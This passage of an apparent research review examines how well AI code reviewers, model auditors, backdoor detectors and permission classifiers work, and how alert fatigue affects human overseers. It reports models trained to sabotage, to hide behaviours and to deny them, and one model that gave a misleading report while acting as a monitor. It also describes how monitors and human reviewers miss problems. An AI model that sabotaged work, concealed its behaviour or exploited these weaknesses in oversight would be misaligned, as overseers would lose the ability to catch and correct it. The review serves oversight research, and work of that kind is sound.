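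Putting the reason first also made some models miss more bugs. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, but its misses rose from 2 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini's misses rose from 3 to 16. Part of the improvement therefore came from accepting more modules, whether or not they had bugs. But GPT-4.1 also became better at telling buggy modules from correct ones, since a rejection now multiplied the odds of a bug by 4.7 instead of 1.7. Gemma 4 improved with no increase in misses.

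All three of Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanations and fixes came too late to correct it. This fits Mahmud's finding that reasoning given after the verdict does not help. It also fits the 61 cases Jin and Chen found in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of those cases, GPT-4o rejected the program and then described it as if it were correct.

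The order of output accounts for the lack of improvement, but not for the rise in false rejections from 26% to 73%. A plausible cause of the rise is that the request for a fix was already in the prompt when GPT-4o answered, and made it more likely to judge that something needed fixing. Nobody has yet reversed the order of output in Jin and Chen's own prompts to see how many of the false rejections would remain.

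The order matters less for models that already reason at length before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, improved only from 96.9% to 98.2%, the best result in the study.

Taking several answers from one model did not help. Mahmud took the majority verdict of five answers from each of three models, but each model gave the same verdict all five times on at least 93% of modules. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of 228 modules. Agreement among samples had been a useful sign of accuracy for activation oracles, whose wrong guesses tend to vary, but these reviewers repeat the same mistake. The weaker models' stated confidence was no better a guide to accuracy. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and got 48 wrong.

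Agreement between different models was more informative. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 modules and were right on 217 of them. An engineer would then need to simulate the remaining 9 modules.

Most models also did better when they could compare the two modules in a pair. GPT-4.1 judged both modules correctly in 40% of pairs when it was given them separately. When it was given them together, it picked the correct one in 62% of pairs, whichever order they came in. But a real reviewer has no correct version to compare with.

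### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will often reject a buggy program for a bug that doesn't exist, and a test that looks only at verdicts counts that rejection as correct. Mahmud therefore checked the reasons given for all 1,309 correct rejections. Two AI judges compared each reason with the real bug, a third settled disagreements, and a human checked every reason the judges labelled false.

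Overall, 94% of the reasons identified the real bug, including all 113 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset but blamed a legal construct and did not mention the reset, so an engineer who followed their advice would have changed the wrong line.

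Each judge rated explanations from its own developer's models more favourably, in one case by up to 9 percentage points, so Mahmud used judges from different companies.

The older models Jin and Chen tested were worse at diagnosis. When they correctly rejected a buggy program, they named the right type of bug in their explanations only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. They described the right symptom over 90% of the time, but a symptom such as "incorrect output" fits almost any bug.

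The kind of bug in a test also affects how many bugs AI reviewers miss. For 42 of the circuit designs, Mahmud tested 12 models on both a real bug from an AI code generator and an artificial one, made by changing a single operation in the correct module. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. The artificial bugs may be easier to catch because they stand out from the code around them, whereas a code generator's mistake sits in code written to look right. False rejections hardly differed, at 22% and 21%, as expected, since the correct modules were the same. A developer who tests a reviewer only with artificial bugs may therefore underestimate how many real ones it misses.

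### Scientific reviews that miss the error

A review of a scientific paper normally has a section for weaknesses, and some AI reviewers learn to fill it whatever the paper is like. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a review system partly by rewarding complete reviews. A review earned a quarter of the completeness reward for each of four parts: a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. A review that listed no weaknesses would have lost a quarter of that reward, even if the paper had none.

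A reviewer can list weaknesses and still miss the important one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) developed a test for this in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They altered nearly 150 full papers so that a step in the reasoning no longer followed, which gave them a faulty and an original version of each. Fang and colleagues used 115 of the altered papers, each with one injected error in a finding, a result or a conclusion, to compare seven review systems. A system succeeded if it mentioned the error among the weaknesses.

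Every system missed most of the errors. ProReviewer listed the most, 27%, followed by AI-Scientist-v2 with 21%. DeepReview and CycleReviewer, which were trained to imitate human reviews, listed 5% and 2%. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its notes but did not treat it as important enough to include in the review.

ProReviewer's comments were still mostly accurate. Two people checked 120 comments from its reviews of 30 ordinary papers and found that the system's notes supported 84% of them and were faithful to the papers. The tests used different papers, but together they suggest that a reviewer can make mostly accurate comments and still miss the flaw that undermines a paper.

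These results probably understate what AI can now do, because the systems compared ran on open models with 8 billion or 397 billion parameters, not on the strongest models available. The test also covers only papers with an injected error. Running the same systems on the unaltered papers would show how often they report a serious flaw in sound reasoning.

### Auditors that always have something to find

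Auditing a whole model is harder than reviewing a program, because the auditor has to decide where to look. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that audit models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then had to make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

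This score gives no credit for finding nothing wrong. Every model has a hidden behaviour, the agent must name ten candidates, and a run with one correct prediction and nine wrong ones counts as a full success. This suits the benchmark's main purpose of comparing tools, since the same rules apply to all of them. But an agent that did well on it might report ten alarming behaviours in a harmless model. The original Llama model would be an obvious control, and Sheshadri and colleagues already use it as a baseline for how often each behaviour occurs without the extra training.

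With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools made the agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it. They attribute the gap partly to agents' difficulty separating signal from noise.

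One tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated system that puts a model through many test scenarios. It supplied the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour, so it would have supplied 50 even for a harmless model. Agents that read the transcript summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the tool. Half of them spent those questions on ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that agents without the tool almost never raised. The success rate fell to 30.9%. The transcripts helped with some behaviours. Agents with them recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted. But they recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the agents that only chatted.

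Another tool altered the model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. The agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

Filtering the output did not solve the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model discard sets of sparse autoencoder features that had no common theme, since these were probably noise, but the tool still gave little benefit on average. A set with a common theme can just reflect the subject of the prompt. The tool did help in some cases. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, agents found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the features and in 1 of 16 without them. The features pointed to a topic, and the agents then asked the model for its views on it.

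### Audits that include clean models

An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) give this as the reason false alarms matter more in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* than in earlier audits, where every model was known to be bad. They audited five harmless models 20 times each. Their best agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 6.2% when no false alarms were allowed. The two false-alarm rates differ by only one of the 100 audits of harmless models, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

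Human auditors' results vary with the difficulty of the case. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team flagged none of three clean models in an easy trial but all three in a harder game.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of its own procedure for auditing models before release. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two clean models. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, examined all five without knowing which was which. Using reports and transcripts from an automated agent, he identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model.

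One of the clean models had given a plainly misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for more examples, found no clear ones and did not flag the model. A tool that stopped after finding each model's most suspicious transcript would have had something to report about all five.

The automated agent did worse on its own, exposing only one of the three saboteurs in its summary and average scores. It had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour of other kinds. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

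The choice of comparison model also mattered. All three saboteurs scored clearly worse than Anthropic's released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the agent could have caught them by comparing them with that model. But the two clean models also scored worse than the released version, so an auditor who treated any worse score as a sign of sabotage would have flagged them too. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the absolute scores "are not meaningful", because they depend on an arbitrary mix of test prompts.

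The wording of the auditor's question can have a similar effect. In a separate check of the five models, Treutlein and colleagues asked an AI grader to look for any flaw, however subtle, that could indicate sabotage, and it found such flaws in the clean models' work. When they asked it to look for clear signs of sabotage, such as destructive actions that could not be mistakes, it found none in the clean models' work and some in every saboteur's.

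A detector can also wrongly flag clean models that differ from the ones its developers used. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. The check measures how training changed a model's weights and flags the model if it scores higher than every clean model in a reference set. The published false-alarm rate was based only on clean models that had gone through the same kind of training. In a test of six clean models, including some with different training settings, two scored 5% and 6% above the cut-off.

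The researchers removed both false alarms by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size among clean models, and the check still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. Rescaling helped here because the overall size of the changes reflected the training settings, and the researchers used a fixed cut-off that did not depend on the model under test. But six clean models are very few, since all six would pass about a quarter of the time even if the true false-alarm rate were one in five.

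## What happens to people who see too many alerts?

False alarms take up an overseer's time, and they may also change how the overseer treats the next alert. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and network security teams, which have dealt with this for years. Both ignore or dismiss most of the alerts they get, but it is much less clear why.

### Three reasons to ignore an alert

A doctor who dismisses the fortieth alert of the day may be tired, or she may have learned from earlier false alarms that the system is usually wrong. She may also have read the alert and judged correctly that it didn't matter for this patient. People often call all three "alert fatigue", but they need different remedies. Rest helps a tired doctor, while a distrustful one needs a more accurate tool and some time to notice the improvement. A doctor who dismisses alerts correctly doesn't need to change, although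 the tool is wasting her time.

The three explanations also predict different patterns:

| Explanation | When people respond less | Which alerts they ignore | Effect of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Later in a session, even if the alerts are accurate | All kinds, including important ones | They respond more again |
| Learned distrust | After false alarms, at any time of day | Those from the tool that was wrong, including true ones | Little or none |
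| Low base rate | Whenever few alerts matter | Mostly those that don't matter | None |

An override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss, doesn't show why they dismiss them. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. They also suggest comparing types of alert. If clinicians override every type at a similar rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If they override some types much more than others, the cause may be the design of those alerts or a misjudgement of their importance.

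This would separate harmful dismissals from correct ones, but not tiredness from distrust, since both make people respond to fewer of the alerts that matter. To tell those two causes apart, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving people a break without changing the tool, or improving the tool without giving them a break.

Definitions in network security have a similar problem. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) say that alert fatigue occurs when any of three measures exceeds what a site will tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Only the fall in accuracy comes close to measuring tiredness. An understaffed team would leave many alerts uninvestigated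 even if nobody on it were tired.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

Many hospitals use software that warns doctors when they are about to prescribe two drugs that interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these warnings and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined what happened to the patients.

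In some hospitals, most overrides seem to be a reasonable response to alerts that rarely matter. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against medical records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system may be higher. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts its software classed as very severe. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something to the prescriber in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused about half of the alerts.

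Other overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often, and found 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The alert system in this study had already filtered out many unimportant warnings, and providers accepted 40% of the rest, about twice the share implied by O'Sullivan and colleagues' estimate. The low base rate therefore explains many overrides, but providers also dismissed warnings they should have followed.

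*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested rival explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for example about vaccinations or cancer screening, and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder, which counts against simple overwork as the explanation. But the chance of accepting any one reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

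If the extra reminders caused this drop, adding more could reduce the total number clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the study's median of 3.2, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. However, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who get more reminders may also have patients with more complicated needs.

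Ancker and colleagues found little sign that people simply get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders from their launch, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Many patients may have been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season. An earlier study of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial did find a decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

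Results from removing useless alerts are also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. The pharmacists may have begun to trust the remaining alerts, but the rate could have fallen without any change in their behavior. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. A better test would be whether they respond to the same important alerts more often than before.

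In interviews, some hospital staff distinguish distrust from tiredness. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not get effective alerts, and therefore "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This person would count as a success in a survey that measured only tiredness. Staff may also switch alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some studies, staff disabled alarms because nurses had been unable to keep up with them in the past.

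### What security analysts mean by a false positive

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer network for attacks. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 in seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. The figure in the title is the impression of one analyst, who said that 99% of the alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them".

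Most of these alarms are what analysts call benign triggers, where the software correctly detected what it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate reason. One customer sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts can't turn the alarm off, because a real attack would trigger it too. An earlier interview study found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem, which is less surprising if they were thinking only of tool errors.

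An AI oversight tool might correctly report that an agent deleted files, even though the user had asked it to. Reducing such alerts would require giving the monitor information about what the user had authorised, rather than making it better at spotting deletions.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines four years of alerts from the network monitoring tool at an American supercomputing centre. The tool raised about 115.6 million alerts, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. About 49% came from harmless activity and at least 27% from failed attacks. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks, but that was still over 11,000 alerts for at most 11 attacks, because one attack can set off many. An intruder who broke into a database server in 2021 triggered more than 1,000, nearly all by using the server to probe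 other machines. An analyst can therefore ignore most of the alerts from an attack and still catch it, although the first alerts may come after the damage has begun.

Ignoring every alert can lead to serious harm. In 2013, a security tool at the American retailer Target detected software that was stealing customers' card details. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool. That would be learned distrust, but a single case isn't enough to rule out tiredness or a judgement that the alarm was probably another harmless one.

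### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. They can act when it sounds, which researchers call compliance, and they can stop checking for themselves while it is silent, called reliance. A night guard who runs to the door whenever the alarm goes off but also walks the corridors every hour is complying with the alarm without relying on its silence. Another guard may ignore the alarm because the wind keeps setting it off, yet still rely on its silence and never walk the corridors.

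People have reason to comply less with alerts when a tool raises false alarms, and to rely on it less when it misses problems. Designers usually worry more about misses, so they set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the result the "cry wolf" phenomenon. Frequent false alarms can lower trust, and people then respond more slowly and less often. When trust is high, people may rely on a tool more than is warranted.

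Laboratory results on false alarms are inconsistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports experiments in which people looked for road hazards with warning sounds to help them. When the sounds included false alarms as well as misses, participants ignored them, even when the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier driving studies had found that people comply less with a less reliable system, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms had a benefit, because people who had learned to ignore the system were still watching the road and so were less affected when it missed something.

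Treating a lack of security alerts as a sign of safety is risky. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that occurred while the alerts were being recorded. Reducing false alarms would save a security team a great deal of time but would not help it find those four attacks.

If a display highlights something in every transcript, an overseer can't use the absence of highlights to decide which transcripts to open. Within a transcript, however, some passages are unhighlighted, and an overseer who has stopped believing the highlights may still skip those passages. That overseer complies too little with the highlights and relies too much on their absence.

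### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if no tool has ever given them a false alarm. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that it is hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets are present in well under 1% of cancer screenings and baggage checks.

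One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. This can be reasonable. Suppose each image gives the searcher an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless images and on 3 for images with a target. If p is the share of images with a target, and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the searcher keeps the total cost lowest by reporting every image whose impression exceeds

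cut-off = 1.5 + ln((1 − p) / (p × k)) / 3

| Share of images with a target | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cut-off | Targets missed | Harmless images reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a perfectly rational searcher in this model would miss about half of the rare targets, more than the 30% missed in the experiment. The higher cut-off is a mistake only when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is for a bomb in a suitcase or an AI agent sabotaging its developer. Likewise, if one alert in 1,000 matters, ignoring them all is correct 99.9% of the time, but it may still be a bad policy if missing the one that matters does much more harm than checking a false alarm.

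*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people may also miss targets because they stop searching too early when they expect to find nothing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that wandering attention was the main reason they missed rare ones. If so, the effect is closer to tiredness or boredom than to a sensible change of cut-off.

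Both kinds of explanation are reasons to prefer selective tools, because harmful transcripts make up a larger share of what these tools pass on. If a tool highlights something in every transcript, its reader still has to search all of them for the rare harmful ones.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated classifier would take over most of these decisions by default, a setting it calls auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The company therefore tested what people do when a command is harmful.

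Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described to them as a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where they disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

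| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like fatigue, which can explain only a small part of the failure because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. If everyone had done as well as the early group, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses, or about 4%.

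Even the decline may have causes other than tiredness. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned testers to see the dangerous command early or late, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. They had also seen dozens of harmless prompts by then and had good reason to expect another. A study could separate this expectation from tiredness by giving some testers a break before the dangerous command, or by mixing in more dangerous commands from the start.

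Learned distrust is a weaker explanation, because a permission prompt is not a warning that something is wrong. It appears whether or not there is danger, as do the highlights from a tool that marks something in every transcript. Users seem to pay more attention when Claude presents a plan for approval. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that fatigue does not stop them from objecting altogether, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

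Many users also avoid the prompts, much as hospital staff disabled alarms, and so lose the protection the prompts offer. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned permission checks off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The study has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users could safely do without the prompts. The testers worked in an artificial workspace where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer on a real project. Permission prompts are also different from highlights, because they require consent to an action instead of showing the reader where to look. People may treat a coloured passage with more care than a prompt they must answer before they can continue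 working.

The report on the study also doesn't give the classifier's false-alarm rate, without which the 89% means little. According to an earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a previous version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Its fast first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check that reasons before answering then cleared most of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher false-alarm rate, 31.9%, on tasks designed to be ambiguous.

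At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. But most false alarms never reach a person. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and the user has to take over the approvals only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms therefore use computing time and cause some delay, but take little of the user's attention.

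Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Can more review let more danger through?

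If people do get worse with every alert, asking them to review everything could be less safe than asking them to review a selection. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. It used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which Turan had labelled as either needing approval or too dangerous to allow. A language model gave the less obvious ones a risk score, and fixed rules scored the rest. Actions below a chosen score went ahead automatically, and a simulated human reviewed the others. The chance that this reviewer judged an action correctly after ℓ reviews was

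reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of actions the reviewer can review before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 25 actions, 60% reliable after 45, and 20% reliable from the 65th on.

| Reviews before tiredness sets in | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing everything |
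|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything let more danger through than reviewing about two thirds of the actions. Each extra review gives the person a chance to catch one more dangerous action but makes them less reliable on all later ones, and past a certain point the loss is larger than the gain.

This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says. If the simulated reviewer never tired, reviewing everything would catch every dangerous action. It also never recovers, whereas a real reviewer could take a break or hand over to a colleague. The safest share of actions to review also depends on the actions in the test, two thirds of which were dangerous, and on how well the risk scores separated them from the harmless ones, so an organisation could not take 64% as a target for its own reviewers.

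Unlike the simulated reviewer, which starts out perfect, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early on. Sparing them the later prompts would therefore have raised the catch rate from about 5% to 17% at best. For reviewers like these, finding out why they approve a dangerous command while they are still fresh would help more than showing them fewer prompts.

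## When do people trust a highlight that means nothing?

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong cue (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the tool did not mark it (an error of omission). One meaningless highlight can cause both. Suppose an AI agent deletes a safety log in the ninth passage of a transcript, but the tool highlights a harmless joke in the third. An overseer might report the joke as misconduct and stop reading before reaching the deletion.

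An overseer who knew that the highlight was meaningless would keep reading after checking it. Suppose one transcript in three contains a harmful passage, and the tool highlights one of a transcript's twelve passages at random. If the highlighted passage is harmless, the chance of a harmful one elsewhere falls only from 33.3% to 31.4%, so the overseer has almost as much reason to keep reading as before.

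### How a cue cuts a search short

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured what people do after a cue points to the wrong place. They had 163 people look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background that resembled breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. For one group, a red circle marked the T in 75% of those images and an L in the rest. For a second group, it marked the T in 25% of them. Both groups also saw circles on half of the images without a T. A third group saw no circles.

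| | Reliable circles | Unreliable circles | No circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found, all images | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| Ts found when the circle marked the T | 89% | 84% | – |
| Ts found when the circle marked an L | 42% | 62% | – |
| Time to answer when there was no T but the circle marked an L | 3.3 s | 4.5 s | 4.4 s |

Reliable circles helped overall, but when they were wrong, people stopped searching sooner and missed more Ts. Unreliable circles did not have this effect. Stopping early was partly sensible, because when a circle marked an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20% in the reliable group and 43% in the unreliable group.

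A highlight is therefore most dangerous when people trust it more than its accuracy justifies. If the reliable circles had dropped to 25% accuracy without anyone noticing, people would have found about 54% of the Ts, fewer than with no circles at all. The same could happen with oversight tools, since Bajwa and Poesio's best probe for detecting high-stakes conversations missed far more of them when the data changed.

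People may also be slow to learn how bad a cue is. In the unreliable group, a circle marked a T 12.5% of the time, counting images without a T. Participants estimated 23.2%, even after getting feedback on 50 practice images and then seeing 300 more. An overseer who never finds out which highlights were wrong has even less to learn from.

A cue can also affect how people judge what they find. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people searching mammograms were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign lump when a cue was wrong. The same laboratory has found this effect in only some of its experiments.

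### Marks on most normal mammograms

Radiologists have worked with highlights for decades. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the decision to the radiologist. Older versions could leave a case unmarked, but they marked 73 of 89 cancer-free cases (82%) in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* and 200 of 242 (83%) in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*. A newer AI-based system marked 126 of the same 242 cases (52%).

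In the first of the early laboratory studies, 19 radiologists read mammograms from women who had been cleared at screening, some of whom later developed cancer. With marks on the images, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without them. But they also recalled healthy women for more tests in 23.9% of readings, up from 17.0%. The odds of cancer among recalled women were about 1.9 times the odds among all the women in the study without the marks, and 1.8 times with them. So with the marks, the radiologists recalled more women but were no better at telling which ones had cancer.

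By 2008, radiologists were using computer-aided detection software for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without it. In both groups, they detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women.

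The 107 radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes did not detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. The study was not randomised, so mammograms read with and without the software may have differed in ways its statistical adjustments did not correct for. The study is good evidence that the software brought no large benefit in practice, but weaker evidence that it caused radiologists to miss cancers.

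The most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider is that the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks because nearly all of them were wrong. Lehman and colleagues cite one large study in which the marks had no effect on radiologists' judgments. In another, radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them. If radiologists ignore false marks but still treat unmarked areas as safe, the software can lead them to miss lesions without causing many false recalls.

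### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Researchers can measure the effect of a wrong suggestion directly by supplying one on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

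| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, an error of commission. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs. For the same reason, improvements in AI have not made the results out of date.

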